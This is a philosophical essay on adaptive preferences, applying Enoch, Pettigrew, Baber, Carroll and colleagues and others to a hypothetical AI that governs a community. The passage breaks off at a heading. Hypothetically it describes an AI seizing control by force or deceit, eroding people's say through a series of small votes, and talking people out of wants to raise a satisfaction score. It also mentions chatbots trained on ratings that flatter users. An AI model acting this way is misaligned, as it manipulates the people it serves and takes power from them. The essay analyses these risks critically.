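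In the community, whether a want for full care is a person's own depends on how the AI came to power. If it seized control by force or deceit, it violated the oldest members' right to govern themselves. If some of them lost interest in politics as a result, their want for full care has an autonomy deficit, perhaps a large one. But if the same people, well informed and under no pressure, voted to hand over control, nobody violated their rights, and if they are content now, their contentment may be entirely their own. An AI that examined only their present state of mind could not tell the two groups apart.

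The young members are harder to classify. If everyone is entitled to a share in governing that earlier generations cannot give away, then the AI has wronged the young members since birth in both versions. If nobody has such an entitlement, their wants may be autonomous in both, because even a violent takeover may have wronged only their grandparents. A third member might have learnt the cello in the free time that full care allows, and her taste for it is like the prisoner's love of the piano.

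Enoch's criterion lets an AI doubt a want without holding that political participation belongs to a good life. But the AI then needs a standard of justice instead of a standard of flourishing, since it must know who is entitled to what. Enoch answers a similar worry by saying that no one needs a complete theory because clear cases of injustice usually suffice. Overthrowing a government by force is probably a clear case, but keeping people born afterwards healthy, comfortable and without a vote is not. The AI would also be judging its own conduct.

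A finding of injustice would not entitle the AI to override anyone. Enoch says that an autonomy deficit is no reason to interfere, but only weakens or removes one reason not to, which is respect for the person's own commitments. Practical reasons against interfering remain, such as the tendency of interventions to go wrong. The person's sovereignty also remains a reason, one that Enoch thinks matters especially in politics and left for a later paper.

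He is more confident about help. People have reason to support a friend's somewhat ill-conceived project because this helps the friend write his own life story, and that reason is surely weaker if an injustice against the friend produced the project. This matters for an AI with residual kindness because many of its decisions are about what to supply. But an AI that provides everything can hardly withhold something without controlling how people live.

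### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, agrees with Enoch that the problem is how a preference arose, not its content. But he denies that an unjust cause is always enough to make a preference nonautonomous.

One of Pettigrew's counterexamples is a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prizes self-sufficiency. He cannot stop street attacks or police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value working with them. Even if he could now end the homophobia alone, he would choose to do it with them. This preference is adaptive and was produced by oppression, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices that follow from it nonautonomous.

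In another case, a society believes that men are innately wise and so never criticises or restrains boys. It raises girls much as many good parents today raise children, giving them freedom but correcting them when they are selfish or cruel. The men end up with rotten values, while the women end up with sound ones. The women have adapted to an unjust system's restrictions, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their preferences lack any autonomy.

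Enoch could reply that the activist may have made the preference his own in the way Enoch describes, and that the injustice in the girls' upbringing may have been as incidental to their good values as the kidnapping was to the piano. But Enoch relies on intuition to tell which injustices are incidental, so his criterion gives little help to people whose intuitions differ. The girls' case is still useful for thinking about AI, since an AI might make a member more patient or less warlike by preventing her from holding power, and few would say that her patience belongs to someone else.

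Pettigrew's other objection is that Enoch's account may be circular. One sign that a society is unjust is that its people do not get what they want, or get only what they have learnt to want through the bad kind of adaptation. Pettigrew imagines a society that gives women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest. The women become moderately altruistic, the men moderately self-centred, and both are satisfied. If their preferences are sound, it is hard to call the society oppressive. But on Enoch's account, their preferences are sound only if the society is not oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact about whether the preferences are sound or the society is oppressive, however much anyone knows about it.

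The young members' situation is close to this. The AI brings them up in comfort and then satisfies the wants that this upbringing produced. Whether that is unjust seems to depend partly on whether they would have wanted a say, but whether their lack of interest counts depends on whether the arrangement is unjust. One way to avoid this circularity is to say that people have a right to a say whether or not they want it. Another is to find a wrong that does not depend on anyone's present wants, such as a violent takeover. But the young members might reject the moral claim that the first solution requires, and the second may not apply to them.

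### How the pressure worked

Pettigrew accepts in the Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* that unjust social pressure can spoil consent. He asks why it does so only some of the time, and proposes that it matters how the pressure works.

Pettigrew discusses a woman who offers a visitor an ornament because she always wants others to have what they want. She came to want this because her family punished her for seeking anything for herself, or because her society penalised people like her for doing so. Really wanting to give is safer for her than pretending to, since she might slip up. Pettigrew thinks the visitor does wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than if she had not offered it and much less than if he had threatened her. Pettigrew also discusses a person who consents to risky surgery because everything in her society, from school lessons to films, has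 taught her that only a productive life is worth living. He thinks her consent, like the first woman's, is not fully effective.

Holt has never wanted children, but their society penalises childless people and their partner also pressures them, so they give in and have a child. Raising the child leads Holt to see imaginative play, which once looked repetitive, as a way of forming a bond, and correcting the child as a way of helping it find out who it wants to be. Pettigrew says that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, their consent is fully effective, even though they would never have had these preferences without unjust pressure.

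Holt, unlike the giver, formed a preference by attending to the thing itself. Pettigrew compares this to an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, in which a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law undignified comes, through patient reflection, to see her as spontaneous. He explains the difference between Holt and the giver by how much room each mechanism leaves for free agency. Threats leave little room to decide what to prefer. A one-sided information environment may leave more, but it deprives people of other ways of thinking. Forced contact with something, however unjust, can leave people free to make up their own minds about it.

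Members of the community may have come to want full care in different ways. One may have grown up in a family that shunned anyone who criticised the AI, so she learnt not to want anything it had not offered. She is like the giver. Another may have been taught in every lesson and story that human government led to war. That might be largely true, but if she never heard a serious case for the other side, she is closer to the patient. A third remembers her years on a council, has lived under full care for decades, and now values the time it gives her with her grandchildren. Like Holt, she knows what she gave up and has looked closely at what she got.

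The comparison with Holt is weaker for a young member. She may have paid close attention to full care, but she has no experience of governing, whereas Holt knew life without children before they had one. Since a preference compares two things, attending to only one of them may not be enough. Pettigrew doesn't discuss this, but his insistence on access to alternative ways of thinking suggests that the young member needs more than familiarity with her own life.

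His account also has an uncomfortable consequence. If an AI seized control unjustly but left people free to think about the life it gave them, those who came to value that life could consent to its continuing. The seizure would still be wrong, but the AI could use its victims' later approval as real permission. Enoch's criterion would make that much harder.

### Hidden influence and the person's own appraisal

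Enoch's criterion and Pettigrew's both require a judgement about injustice. Colburn's, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), depends instead on what the person can know about her own want. Colburn agrees with Elster that unconscious adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks that Elster did not explain why. He attributes the problem to covert influence, where the person is *necessarily* unaware of the true explanation of her preference and so cannot have decided on that preference for herself.

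The fox could lose his preference by becoming aware of its cause, since he can hardly go on thinking "these grapes are sour, and I think so only because I can't reach them". But a preference can also survive the discovery of a hidden cause. A woman may never have noticed that she likes a tune because her mother used to hum it, but learning this need not make her like it any less.

Bruckner (2011) replied in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn had not shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Enoch similarly notes that unseen causes at least partly shape many of our preferences, and perhaps all of them. If being unaware of a want's cause were enough to stop it being our own, few of our wants would be our own. But Colburn's word "necessarily" narrows the claim, which may apply only to wants that depend on concealment.

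This suggests that the AI could, without a theory of justice, tell a member of the community how her want for full care probably arose. If she says she already knew and likes the arrangement anyway, the influence was not covert in Colburn's sense. If the want could only have formed while she was unaware of its source, Colburn would doubt that it was her decision. Her reaction is imperfect evidence, because a person who learns how she got a preference can keep it out of habit or give it up out of embarrassment.

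Bruckner (*In defense of adaptive preferences*, 2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He uses a different test to separate them from irrational and unworthy ones: the person's own appraisal of the preference. Among the tests that look at a want's history, this departs least from the members' own terms, because the members themselves judge whether the adaptation was a good one.

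The test would catch some members, such as one who asks for full care but wishes she still cared who governed. But it is weakest in the most worrying cases. The woman who goes hungry for her husband and sons approves of her preference at every level. Pettigrew describes how this can happen. A man's preferences first adapt to what his community permits. Because the community also restricts what sort of person he may be, he then comes to prefer having those preferences. If most members approve of wanting full care, the AI learns that they have no inner conflict about it, but not whether their ability to appraise the want adapted along with it.

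### Whether adaptation is the fault

Dorsey (2017), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, doubts that philosophers should study adaptation at all. He takes no position on whether the standard examples are problematic, but claims that if they are, some moral or practical consideration other than their being adaptive must explain why.

Acting on the hungry woman's want ruins her health, but it would do the same if she had been born with the want or got it from a book, so the harm does not show that adaptation makes a want a poor guide. Some may object that an unjust society gave her the want, but an unjust society can also give people wants that have nothing to do with what is feasible. Enoch's account partly supports Dorsey. In it, the teenager's preference is adaptive but has no autonomy deficit unless some injustice is involved, so the deficit depends on injustice rather than adaptation.

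Eftekhari (2020), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, argues that some adaptive preferences involve a mistake in reasoning that arises from the adaptation itself. People compare options by judging them in particular respects and then reaching an overall verdict. They make the mistake when they change what the particular judgements mean, or how much weight each carries, merely because an option has become unavailable.

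Suppose a man with a long commute is choosing between two cars and ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior. He then learns he cannot get the efficient car. If he now decides that interiors matter more, he has made the error, because his commute is just as long. He may still sensibly buy the elegant car. Eftekhari allows that infeasibility can properly affect the overall verdict, and does not think there is a general rule for how much it should count. Some people will keep pursuing a hopeless option because giving it up would betray their most cherished values.

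Dorsey could reply that the fault is still the bad reasoning, and that vanity or flattery can distort someone's judgements just as badly. But Eftekhari has at least shown that one cannot describe the mistake in these cases without mentioning that the option closed. The dispute matters less to an AI than to a philosopher, because on both views the AI should look at people's reasons. A member who once valued voting because it let her stop bad decisions may now call it an empty ceremony. If she has since learnt that votes seldom stopped anything, she has a new reason. If the only change is that she lost her vote, Eftekhari would say that she has changed her judgement without a relevant reason. If she did so entirely on her own, the want is irrational but need not have an autonomy deficit.

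### One want, two standpoints in time

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that there may be no single answer to whether an adapted want is good for the person who has it. The same adaptive preference can be objectionable for a person from one point in her life and unobjectionable from another. Terlazzo relies on the possibility of transformative experiences, which change what a person values so much that she could not properly judge the result beforehand.

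At forty-five, in the middle of a fight over the harbour, the former town councillor who stopped caring about politics would have been dismayed to learn that at sixty-five she would prefer full care. At sixty-five her life suits what she now values, and giving it up to please her younger self would make things worse for her. On Terlazzo's view, the AI need not treat one of these judgements as true and the other as mistaken. But it still has to choose which standpoint to serve, and the view doesn't settle that choice. Serving the present one gives the councillor a life she likes, but it also means that an AI could always improve its record by waiting until people had changed.

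A young member has no such earlier standpoint, because she never had an interest in governing that she would have objected to losing. So an earlier self's objection can't be what is wrong with her preference.

In earlier work, which Enoch credits as a model for his own, Terlazzo assessed how valuable a person's options were when her preference formed. That test could cover the young, since someone can assess the options they grew up with. But whoever applies the test must judge which options are valuable, and the members and an outside critic might disagree about how valuable a vote is to someone who is already safe and healthy.

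### What an AI would have to find out

None of these philosophers wrote about AI, but their positions imply different responses from an AI that has received the request for full care.

| Position | What the AI should do | Facts about the past it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Give the request less weight where an injustice to that member shaped her ranking | How control changed hands, what each member was entitled to, and how much the injustice contributed |
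| Pettigrew | Treat the request as consent if the member formed it by attending to full care itself, with other ideas available to her | What her community penalised, what it taught, and what she has experienced |
| Colburn | Discount the request if the want could have formed only while she was unaware of its cause | The actual cause, and whether she could have known it |
| Bruckner | Grant the request if she approves of the want herself | Very little, since her present appraisal decides |
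| Dorsey | Disregard adaptation and look for some other defect | Only what bears on that other defect |
| Eftekhari | Ask for her reasons, and discount those that changed only because an option closed | Her earlier reasons, and what she learnt in between |
| Terlazzo | Assess the want separately from each point in her life | Her earlier rankings, and when they changed |

An AI that has governed for decades would probably have better records than any human historian. It might know which lessons a child heard, what she wrote in letters and when her opinions changed. These records would help with the positions of Pettigrew and Eftekhari. They would help less with Enoch's, because what a member would have wanted if the AI had never wronged her can only be estimated. Members born after the takeover would have no earlier rankings for the AI to consult.

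Collecting such facts could also do harm. Enoch warns that finding out whether a woman's preference is adaptive may require an inquiry so intrusive that nobody should conduct it. An AI that searched a member's diaries and questioned her family to check whether her wants were her own would intrude on the freedom it meant to protect. Enoch recommends modesty where the facts are unclear, but he recognises that this does not automatically favour leaving people alone, since it is not always clear which course is safer. In the community's case, a mistake could either keep people powerless who would have wanted a say or burden contented people with a government that could fail.

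Even a complete history would not be enough for the AI to decide what to do. If the history showed that injustice had produced a young member's want for full care, the AI would have a reason to give that want less weight, but it would not know what she would have wanted without the injustice. She might have chosen self-rule, a council, or full care again for better reasons.

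## What an AI that grants present wants would do

An AI that gave people what they want now would not have to investigate their pasts, adopt a theory of justice, or compare their wants with a picture of a good life. But "what people want now" can be read in at least four ways, and an AI could treat the same person quite differently depending on which reading it followed.

### Four readings of a present want

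Baber's description of her own diet separates the four. She prefers crusty bread and strong cheese to vegetables and tofu, but they make her gain weight. She has got rid of the craving, and at the supermarket she heads for the vegetables out of habit. If a treatment fixed her metabolism, she would go back to bread and cheese. Suppose the supermarket's manager wants to give her what she wants.

He might go by *reported contentment*, meaning how satisfied she says she is. She has adjusted and doesn't complain, so he changes nothing. He might go by *felt desire*, the yearning she notices in herself. She no longer yearns for cheese, so again he changes nothing. If he goes by her *choice from the options now open*, he finds tofu in her trolley and orders more. If he goes by her *disposition to choose if more were open*, meaning what she would pick with more options and adequate information, he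 should start looking for a convincing low-calorie Stilton.

Her disposition to choose the Stilton is a present want, even though she cannot make that choice yet. It exists now, just as a glass on a shelf is fragile now because it would break if someone dropped it. What she might come to want after years of education may not be a present want, because she may have no such disposition today.

Contentment, desire and choice correspond to the three notions of utility that Sen examined and judged inadequate. Baber proposes that a helper who goes by what people are disposed to choose can still rely on what they want, even when they have very little and do not complain.

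### Baber's argument for the disposition to choose

A person can have a preference in Baber's sense without knowing it. For example, someone may happily study Spanish although she would have chosen Sanskrit if she had heard of it.

Baber's ranking for Jayamma, the kiln worker, has the same form as the one for the fox.

| Rank | The fox | Jayamma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grapes, no frustration | A better job, no outrage or frustration |
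| 2 | No grapes, no frustration | Her present job, no outrage or frustration |
| 3 | No grapes, frustration | Her present job, outrage and frustration |

Like the fox, Jayamma can reach rank 2 by herself, but she can reach rank 1 only if something outside her changes, such as the kiln starting to promote women. Baber calls changing oneself life-adjustment and changing one's conditions life-improvement. Most people think improvement is better, other things being equal. A theory that equates well-being with satisfied desire cannot explain why, because someone who has lost a craving no longer has an unsatisfied one. It also implies that clean water would not benefit people who do not yearn for it. If well-being depends on the ranking instead, a better job would be better for Jayamma even on days when she doesn't think about one.

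A member of the community who has stopped missing politics might similarly rank self-rule without frustration first, full care without frustration second, and full care with frustration third. An AI that went by felt desire would conclude that she had nothing left to ask for, while one that went by her disposition would conclude that she had done all she could by herself and that any further improvement was up to the AI.

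Getting what one prefers does not make one well off, however, because a person can prefer a terrible situation to a worse one. Baber illustrates this with Vasanti, another woman from Nussbaum's fieldwork, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti ranked a home without beatings first, a home with occasional beatings second, and life on the street without beatings third. She had good reason to think that a home without beatings was out of reach. She left her husband when her family, contrary to custom, took her back. Anyone who inferred her wants from her choices during the marriage would have concluded that she wanted to be in it, but her choices showed only that she feared destitution more than beatings. Baber thinks helpers should provide better options rather than settle for satisfying preferences of this kind.

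The dispute between Baber and Nussbaum about the village in Andhra Pradesh depends partly on what each means by a want. Nussbaum's evidence concerns feelings, since the women became discontented about their water only after the government programme. The programme lowered their reported contentment, so an AI that served contentment would have had a reason to keep it out of the village. An AI that served felt desire would have supplied water only after somebody else had made the women angry.

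On Baber's view, they would have chosen clean water all along. Nothing anyone had done had ever made a difference, so they expected nothing would and saw no point in getting upset. She finds it hard to believe that, if asked before the programme began, they would have answered, "We don't like clean water, we enjoy our malnutrition." She also notes that Nussbaum reports no change of heart among them when they began to protest.

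If the women had really preferred dirty water, a helper would have needed *perfectionism*, the view that some ways of living are better for people whatever they want, to justify bringing them clean water. Baber thinks her interpretation makes perfectionism unnecessary here. She also finds the idea of deformed preferences insulting, because it treats poor women as psychologically damaged and in need of instruction. She would rather give them money and public goods such as roads, electricity and policing.

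That advice does not carry over easily to people under full care. Money helps a poor woman get things that other people sell, but a member of the community could have an unlimited allowance and still be unable to buy a say in how the AI governs, since only the AI can grant it.

Water is also an unusually easy case, because the women would have given up hardly anything they cared about to have it clean. We can guess that they would have accepted it without knowing much about their lives. Self-rule has serious drawbacks, and people might die under it. If a member said, "We don't want to govern ourselves, we like being looked after," nobody could dismiss her answer as absurd. Baber makes a good case that poor people seldom prefer poverty, but it does not follow that powerless people seldom prefer to leave power to others.

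Baber also assumes that for any two situations, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. That is plausible for an older member who has governed and remembers what it was like. A young member may have no settled disposition. She might choose self-rule if her grandmother described it to her and full care if her uncle did. Giving her all the relevant information might not help either, because part of it is what governing is like, which she may only be able to learn by governing for some years. So there may be no fact for the AI to discover about what she would choose.

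### Scoring the three arrangements

Suppose an older member scored the three arrangements out of 10 before the AI took control, and scores them again after decades of full care.

| | Self-rule | Council | Full care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before losing power | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| After decades of full care | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Only the order within each row matters. Full care moved from last place to first in what she tells the AI. Its rise from 3 to 6 doesn't mean that she now likes it twice as much, because she may have stopped giving very high or very low scores.

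The AI's best course depends on which reading it follows and on when it asks.

| Reading | Soon after the AI takes control | After decades of full care |
|---|---|---|
| Reported contentment | Change something, though it is unclear what | Keep full care |
| Felt desire | Self-rule, which she misses | Keep full care, since she misses nothing |
| Choice from the options now open | Self-rule if the AI offers it, otherwise the council | Full care |
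| Disposition to choose if more were open | Self-rule | Full care if her ranking has changed, self-rule if only her talk has |

Soon after the takeover, she is living under the arrangement she ranks last, so she says she is discontented. The AI learns from this that something is wrong, but not what to do about it. It might respond with better food and more films, and her ratings might improve. Her felt desire is more specific, because she misses governing. Her choices depend on what the AI offers. If the AI has ruled out self-rule, she will vote for the council, and the AI could then truthfully report that it had given her what she voted for.

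Decades later, full care scores best on contentment, desire and choice. The AI only had to wait for this to happen, though it could have made it happen sooner by deliberately changing what people want. Only an AI that goes by what she is disposed to choose still has something to find out, because her new scores have two possible explanations.

Her ranking may have changed, so that she would now choose full care even with all three arrangements open to her. Or she may only have learnt to put self-rule last when someone asks, though she would still choose it if she thought she could have it. Putting it last may spare her frustration, as Jayamma's silence did. She may be embarrassed to want something that everyone considers impossible, or she may take the AI's question to be about what is realistic.

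Baber discusses a survey question that people may have misunderstood in a similar way. Researchers in many countries asked whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife in various situations. In Nigeria, 44 percent of women said yes in 2003, and 21 percent did in 2013. In Benin, the figure fell from 39 to 10 percent over a similar period. Baber suspects that many of the women who said yes were describing the local code of conduct, not approving of it. A woman who knows of no other code may not notice the difference.

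In support, Baber cites a finding that secondary education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting wife-beating. This may be because educated women know more about how people live elsewhere. But schooling may also have changed what they thought was right, and the surveys cannot separate the two explanations. Similarly, a member who tells the AI that people should not govern themselves may be stating a conviction or reciting a rule.

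### What a credible offer would reveal

The AI cannot tell which explanation is right by asking more questions, because both lead to the same answers. But if self-rule becomes available, a member whose ranking has changed will turn it down, while one who has only learnt to talk as if she didn't want it will accept, as Vasanti left her husband once she had somewhere to go.

Baber's example of people whose preferences really did change is the bank employees whom two men held hostage in a Stockholm vault in 1973. The hostages became attached to their captors and rejected help from officials. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister over the telephone to let her leave with the robbers. A hostage might refuse rescue because she is afraid of a shoot-out, so what they did inside the vault is weak evidence that their preferences had changed. They still defended their captors after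 they were free, which is stronger evidence because that fear no longer applied. An AI would need to be just as careful in interpreting a refusal, since a member may decline self-rule because she dreads the upheaval of the transition, even though she would prefer self-rule once it was running.

She may also refuse because she does not believe the offer. Baber accepts that people whose lives have always been hard may not take an opportunity immediately, because they have learned from experience that such schemes fail. Baber thinks this is why some working-class Americans demand jobs in coal mines. They probably don't prefer mining to green energy work, but doubt that the green jobs will ever arrive.

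A simple calculation shows how much the AI can learn from a refusal. Suppose it starts out thinking that the two explanations are equally likely. If the member's ranking has changed, she will refuse. If only her talk has changed, she will accept if she believes the offer and refuse if she doesn't. Let *b* be the probability that she believes it. After a refusal, the probability that her ranking has really changed is

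1 / (2 − *b*)

If *b* is 0.1, this comes to about 53 percent, so the AI has learnt almost nothing. If *b* is 0.9, it comes to about 91 percent. After decades in which the AI decided everything, *b* might well be low, and repeating the same offer would not raise it much. Keeping some smaller promises might raise it, and so might a trial of self-rule that members had a secure right to reverse. In this simple model, an acceptance settles the matter whatever *b* is, although a real person might also accept to please the AI or because she suspects a test.

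Self-rule raises a difficulty that Vasanti's and Jayamma's cases did not, because a woman can leave a husband or change jobs on her own, but nobody can have self-rule alone. Suppose the community has 3,000 members, and 2,000 of them would choose self-rule if at least 1,000 others did. If the AI asks each member privately whether she will join, and each expects only a handful to say yes, all of them will refuse. The AI might conclude that nobody wants self-rule when two thirds of the members do. It would get a better answer by asking each member how many others would have to join before she did.

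The offer of self-rule also has to come with information, in this case an education in governing, which raises the same doubt as the programme in Andhra Pradesh. If a young member asks for self-rule after two years of the course, she may have discovered a preference she already had, or the course may have given it to her.

The AI would therefore learn most by making the offer before any teaching, to the oldest members, who need little teaching because they remember governing themselves. It has reason to hurry, because fewer of them are left each year. Their choice would not settle what the young want, but it would be the best available evidence of whether decades of full care change what people prefer or mainly how they talk.

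### Christiano and Soares on helping a weaker species

In 2023, Christiano and Soares argued about how a slightly kind AI would treat people, in the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. The post claimed that humans happen to value a broad concern for all kinds of minds, and that an AI will not necessarily share it. Christiano did not dispute that, but he objected to the stronger suggestion that AI systems would care so little about humans that they would kill everyone merely because it was convenient.

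Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of weak agents that already exist. He thought humans would collectively devote much more than a millionth of their resources to it. People care a little about cows getting what cows want, for example, and try not to do things to them that the cows would find perverse if they understood. He did not think this made an AI takeover acceptable, and he estimated about a 50 percent chance that one would kill billions of people.

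Soares doubted that even humans are kind in this sense. He might pay five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they prefer, but not if the same money could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led them to learn the meaning of friendship. He also guessed that people who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship rather than fulfil its desires or leave it alone to mature. He thought that people who want to do right by a weaker creature usually also want to influence what it becomes.

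Soares also thought that "satisfying preferences" could mean too many things. If an AI granted wishes, perhaps only the most careful people would end up alive and well. It might instead go by what people say, what their behaviour reveals, or opinions they have barely thought about. He asked whether an AI satisfying a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. The reading he favoured was roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer, which some alignment researchers call coherent extrapolated volition. He conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, those alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought that few of the ways an AI could care about people would be the right one.

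Christiano replied that ordinary kindness does not have to be so precise. If the creatures really dislike the proposed help, the helper should try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without reflection, go ahead with help that its recipients considered as bad as murder, but said that most people would consult the recipients, learn that they objected, and stop.

Soares answered that he was mainly thinking of creatures whose preferences are not very consistent, rather than creatures who dislike the help. The creatures he had in mind would endorse every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected on reflection, because nobody would have checked in advance what they would want.

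Christiano thought this changed the subject. He was asking whether people would end up with something they considered as bad as death, not whether the help matched some ideal of reflective choice. Attempts to respect someone's preferences often involve respecting their autonomy and self-determination too, and he did not think an AI had to go as far as extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone.

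Soares still thought that giving people power before wisdom could easily ruin them. Teenagers, for example, might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if they had the means. But the conversation made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, rather than kill them.

### What a right to refuse leaves out

Christiano's proposal amounts to a right to refuse. It would protect the members from an AI that imposed a council on them because it thought councils were good for people. It also mostly serves Christiano's purpose, since even people who have adapted to a great deal usually object to being killed.

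The procedure does much less about adapted wants, because it depends on people objecting, and people who have adapted object less. Suppose the AI proposes to the older member that full care should continue. She has no complaint, so the AI has no reason to try something else. If only what she says has changed, and not what she wants, she would choose self-rule over full care, but nothing in the procedure leads the AI to mention self-rule. Similarly, the student of Spanish could be free to drop the class and still never hear of Sanskrit.

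The result also depends on the order in which the AI makes its proposals. If it started with a credible offer of self-rule, the same right to refuse would reveal much more about what members want, since they could accept or decline self-rule at once. But the AI can't propose every arrangement that nobody asks for. To choose which to raise, it has to form a view of what the members might care about.

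Soares's point about endorsing every step applies more directly. Suppose the community starts with self-rule, which most members rank first, and decides twenty kinds of question for itself. The AI offers to take over planning the harvest, and they agree because it does this better than they can. Two years later it offers to manage the water supply, and they agree again. Every vote is free and nobody uses the right to refuse, but after twenty such votes they are living under full care, which they had ranked last.

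Two things could have led them there. Their rankings may have adapted between the votes, so that they judged each new small loss by what they had become used to. Or their rankings may never have changed, and each loss seemed too small to refuse, although they would have rejected all twenty together. In the second case, the AI could have prevented the outcome by putting the whole package to a vote at the beginning. That would also have worked in the first case, but only if somebody had foreseen where the steps led. Once members had adapted, a vote would come too late, because they would approve the whole package.

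Soares expected humans to prefer teaching, which can bring up things that nobody thinks to ask for and that Christiano's helper would miss. But in Soares's example the teacher chooses the lesson. Humans would teach the aliens friendship because humans value it, and an AI might have equally firm ideas about what humans should learn. If it taught the members to want self-rule for that reason, it would be replacing their values with its own standard of flourishing.

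Another participant in the exchange suggested that a helper worried about getting someone's preferences wrong could leave them alone. The AI in the example can't do that, because it already feeds the members and makes their decisions. Stopping would be one of the most drastic things it could do to them.

The same participant also said that caring about someone's preferences can include caring about how that person would want to reflect on them. This is more useful to the AI, which could ask the older member not only which arrangement she wants but also whether she would like to hear about arrangements she has not considered, who should describe them to her, and whether anyone may try to persuade her. Someone who expects little from life may still say she would rather know what she is missing. The AI could then raise self-rule because she had asked to hear about other arrangements, even though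 she would never have asked for self-rule itself. But if she says she would rather not hear about them, that answer may also come from her long adjustment to full care, and the AI would again have only her word to go on.

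## When the helper also changes the wants it serves

The older member's word is also a weak guide because the AI has spent decades shaping what she says. It decides which arrangements the members can live under, living under them affects what they come to want, and the AI consults those wants when deciding what to offer next.

This loop can run even if the AI isn't trying to change anybody. Suppose it opens a school where members can learn to chair meetings, read accounts and settle disputes. The school has 100 places, and 40 members enrol. The AI takes this as a sign of what people want and cuts the school to 40 places. The smaller school attracts less attention, and 25 enrol the next year, so the AI cuts it again. After a few years nobody asks about the school, and the AI closes it. The AI has never refused a request, and each cut matched the demand at the time. A shop that drops unpopular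 goods does much the same, but its customers can go to another shop.

### How a score can reward lower expectations

The loop becomes more dangerous if the AI tries to raise a score for satisfying people's wants. Suppose a member wants a say in ten kinds of decision and has a say in four. The AI's score is the share of these wants that it satisfies, so it starts at 40 percent. The AI has six units of effort to use on her this year. Handing over one more kind of decision would take all six, because the AI would have to train her and repair her mistakes. Persuading her to stop wanting a say in one kind of decision takes one unit, perhaps by remarking a few times that water management is tedious.

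| How the AI spends six units | Decisions she wants a say in | Decisions she has a say in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over one more kind of decision | 10 | 5 | 50 percent |
| Persuades her to drop six wants | 4 | 4 | 100 percent |

The second course scores twice as high as the first, yet she has no more say than before. The following year, the AI can persuade her to stop wanting a say in another decision and then take back control of that decision. She now wants a say in three decisions and has it in all three, so the score stays at 100 percent, even though the AI no longer has to consult her about the fourth.

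This can happen without a plan to manipulate her, because an AI that tries many ways of talking to people and keeps whichever ones raise the score will end up with the persuasive ones.

Scoring the AI on the number of satisfied wants instead of their share would create a different problem. The AI would gain nothing by talking her out of wanting a say in water management, but it would gain by giving her a hundred new wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a taste for a different film every evening.

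### A model of people whose preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an AI that makes decisions, consists of situations, actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed rule that scores each step. In their version, the scoring rule depends on the person's *cognitive state*. Each state has its own scores for the same events, and the AI's actions can move her from one state to another.

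A cognitive state covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and moods, so the model does not separate a changed ranking from a changed belief. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to treat a mere change of belief as a change in what someone values, but they doubt that current methods of learning people's preferences can reliably tell the two apart. An AI using these methods would have the same trouble with the older member, whose low score for self-rule could reflect either beliefs or values.

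In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob scores exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the first exposure lowers the total by 100, the second cancels that loss, and from the third onwards the total is higher than if the AI had left him alone.

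Present Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. The converted Bob wants the AI to always show it. No course of action is best by both Bobs' scores. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. Most people would side with present Bob. But the same scores could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones, and many would then side with the later self. The judgement about which influence is legitimate therefore has to come from outside the model.

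### Eight ways to choose the judge

Let R(*t*, θ) be the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step *t*. Three of the standards that Carroll and colleagues compare add up these scores over all the steps and differ only in which state they use:

- initial wants: the sum of R(*t*, θ₀), where θ₀ is her state at the start
- current wants: the sum of R(*t*, θₜ), where θₜ is her state at each step
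- final wants: the sum of R(*t*, θₕ), where θₕ is her state at the end

They examine eight standards in all.

| Standard | What the AI tries to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initial wants | Satisfy the wants she had at the start | Ignores any later change of mind |
| Current wants | Satisfy the wants she has at each moment | Gains by making her easier to please |
| Final wants | Satisfy the wants she ends up with | Gains even more from changing her, since her earlier objections do not count |
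| Wants without the AI | Satisfy the wants she would have had at each moment if the AI had done nothing | Gives up on helping her improve on those wants, and can still reward influence |
| Current wants, no influence | Satisfy current wants, using only actions that leave her wants to develop as they would have anyway | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| One step ahead | Satisfy current wants and ignore everything after the next step | Still rewards quick tricks, and makes the AI less capable |
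| A chosen set of wants | Satisfy the wants that someone has picked as the correct ones | Someone must pick them |
| Every set of wants | Act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing by all the wants she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Some of these standards resemble methods that developers already use. A recommender system that counts clicks comes close to serving current wants. A chatbot trained on ratings that people give after reading its answers comes close to serving final wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter people. The match is loose, because each method involves many other choices.

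An AI that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to change people slowly, but it may still influence them in ways that work at once. In another of their examples, a sensational headline gets an immediate click but later leaves the reader disillusioned with the service. An AI that looks further ahead would foresee this and avoid the headline, so a longer horizon prevents some kinds of influence and encourages others.

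### Three standards applied to the community

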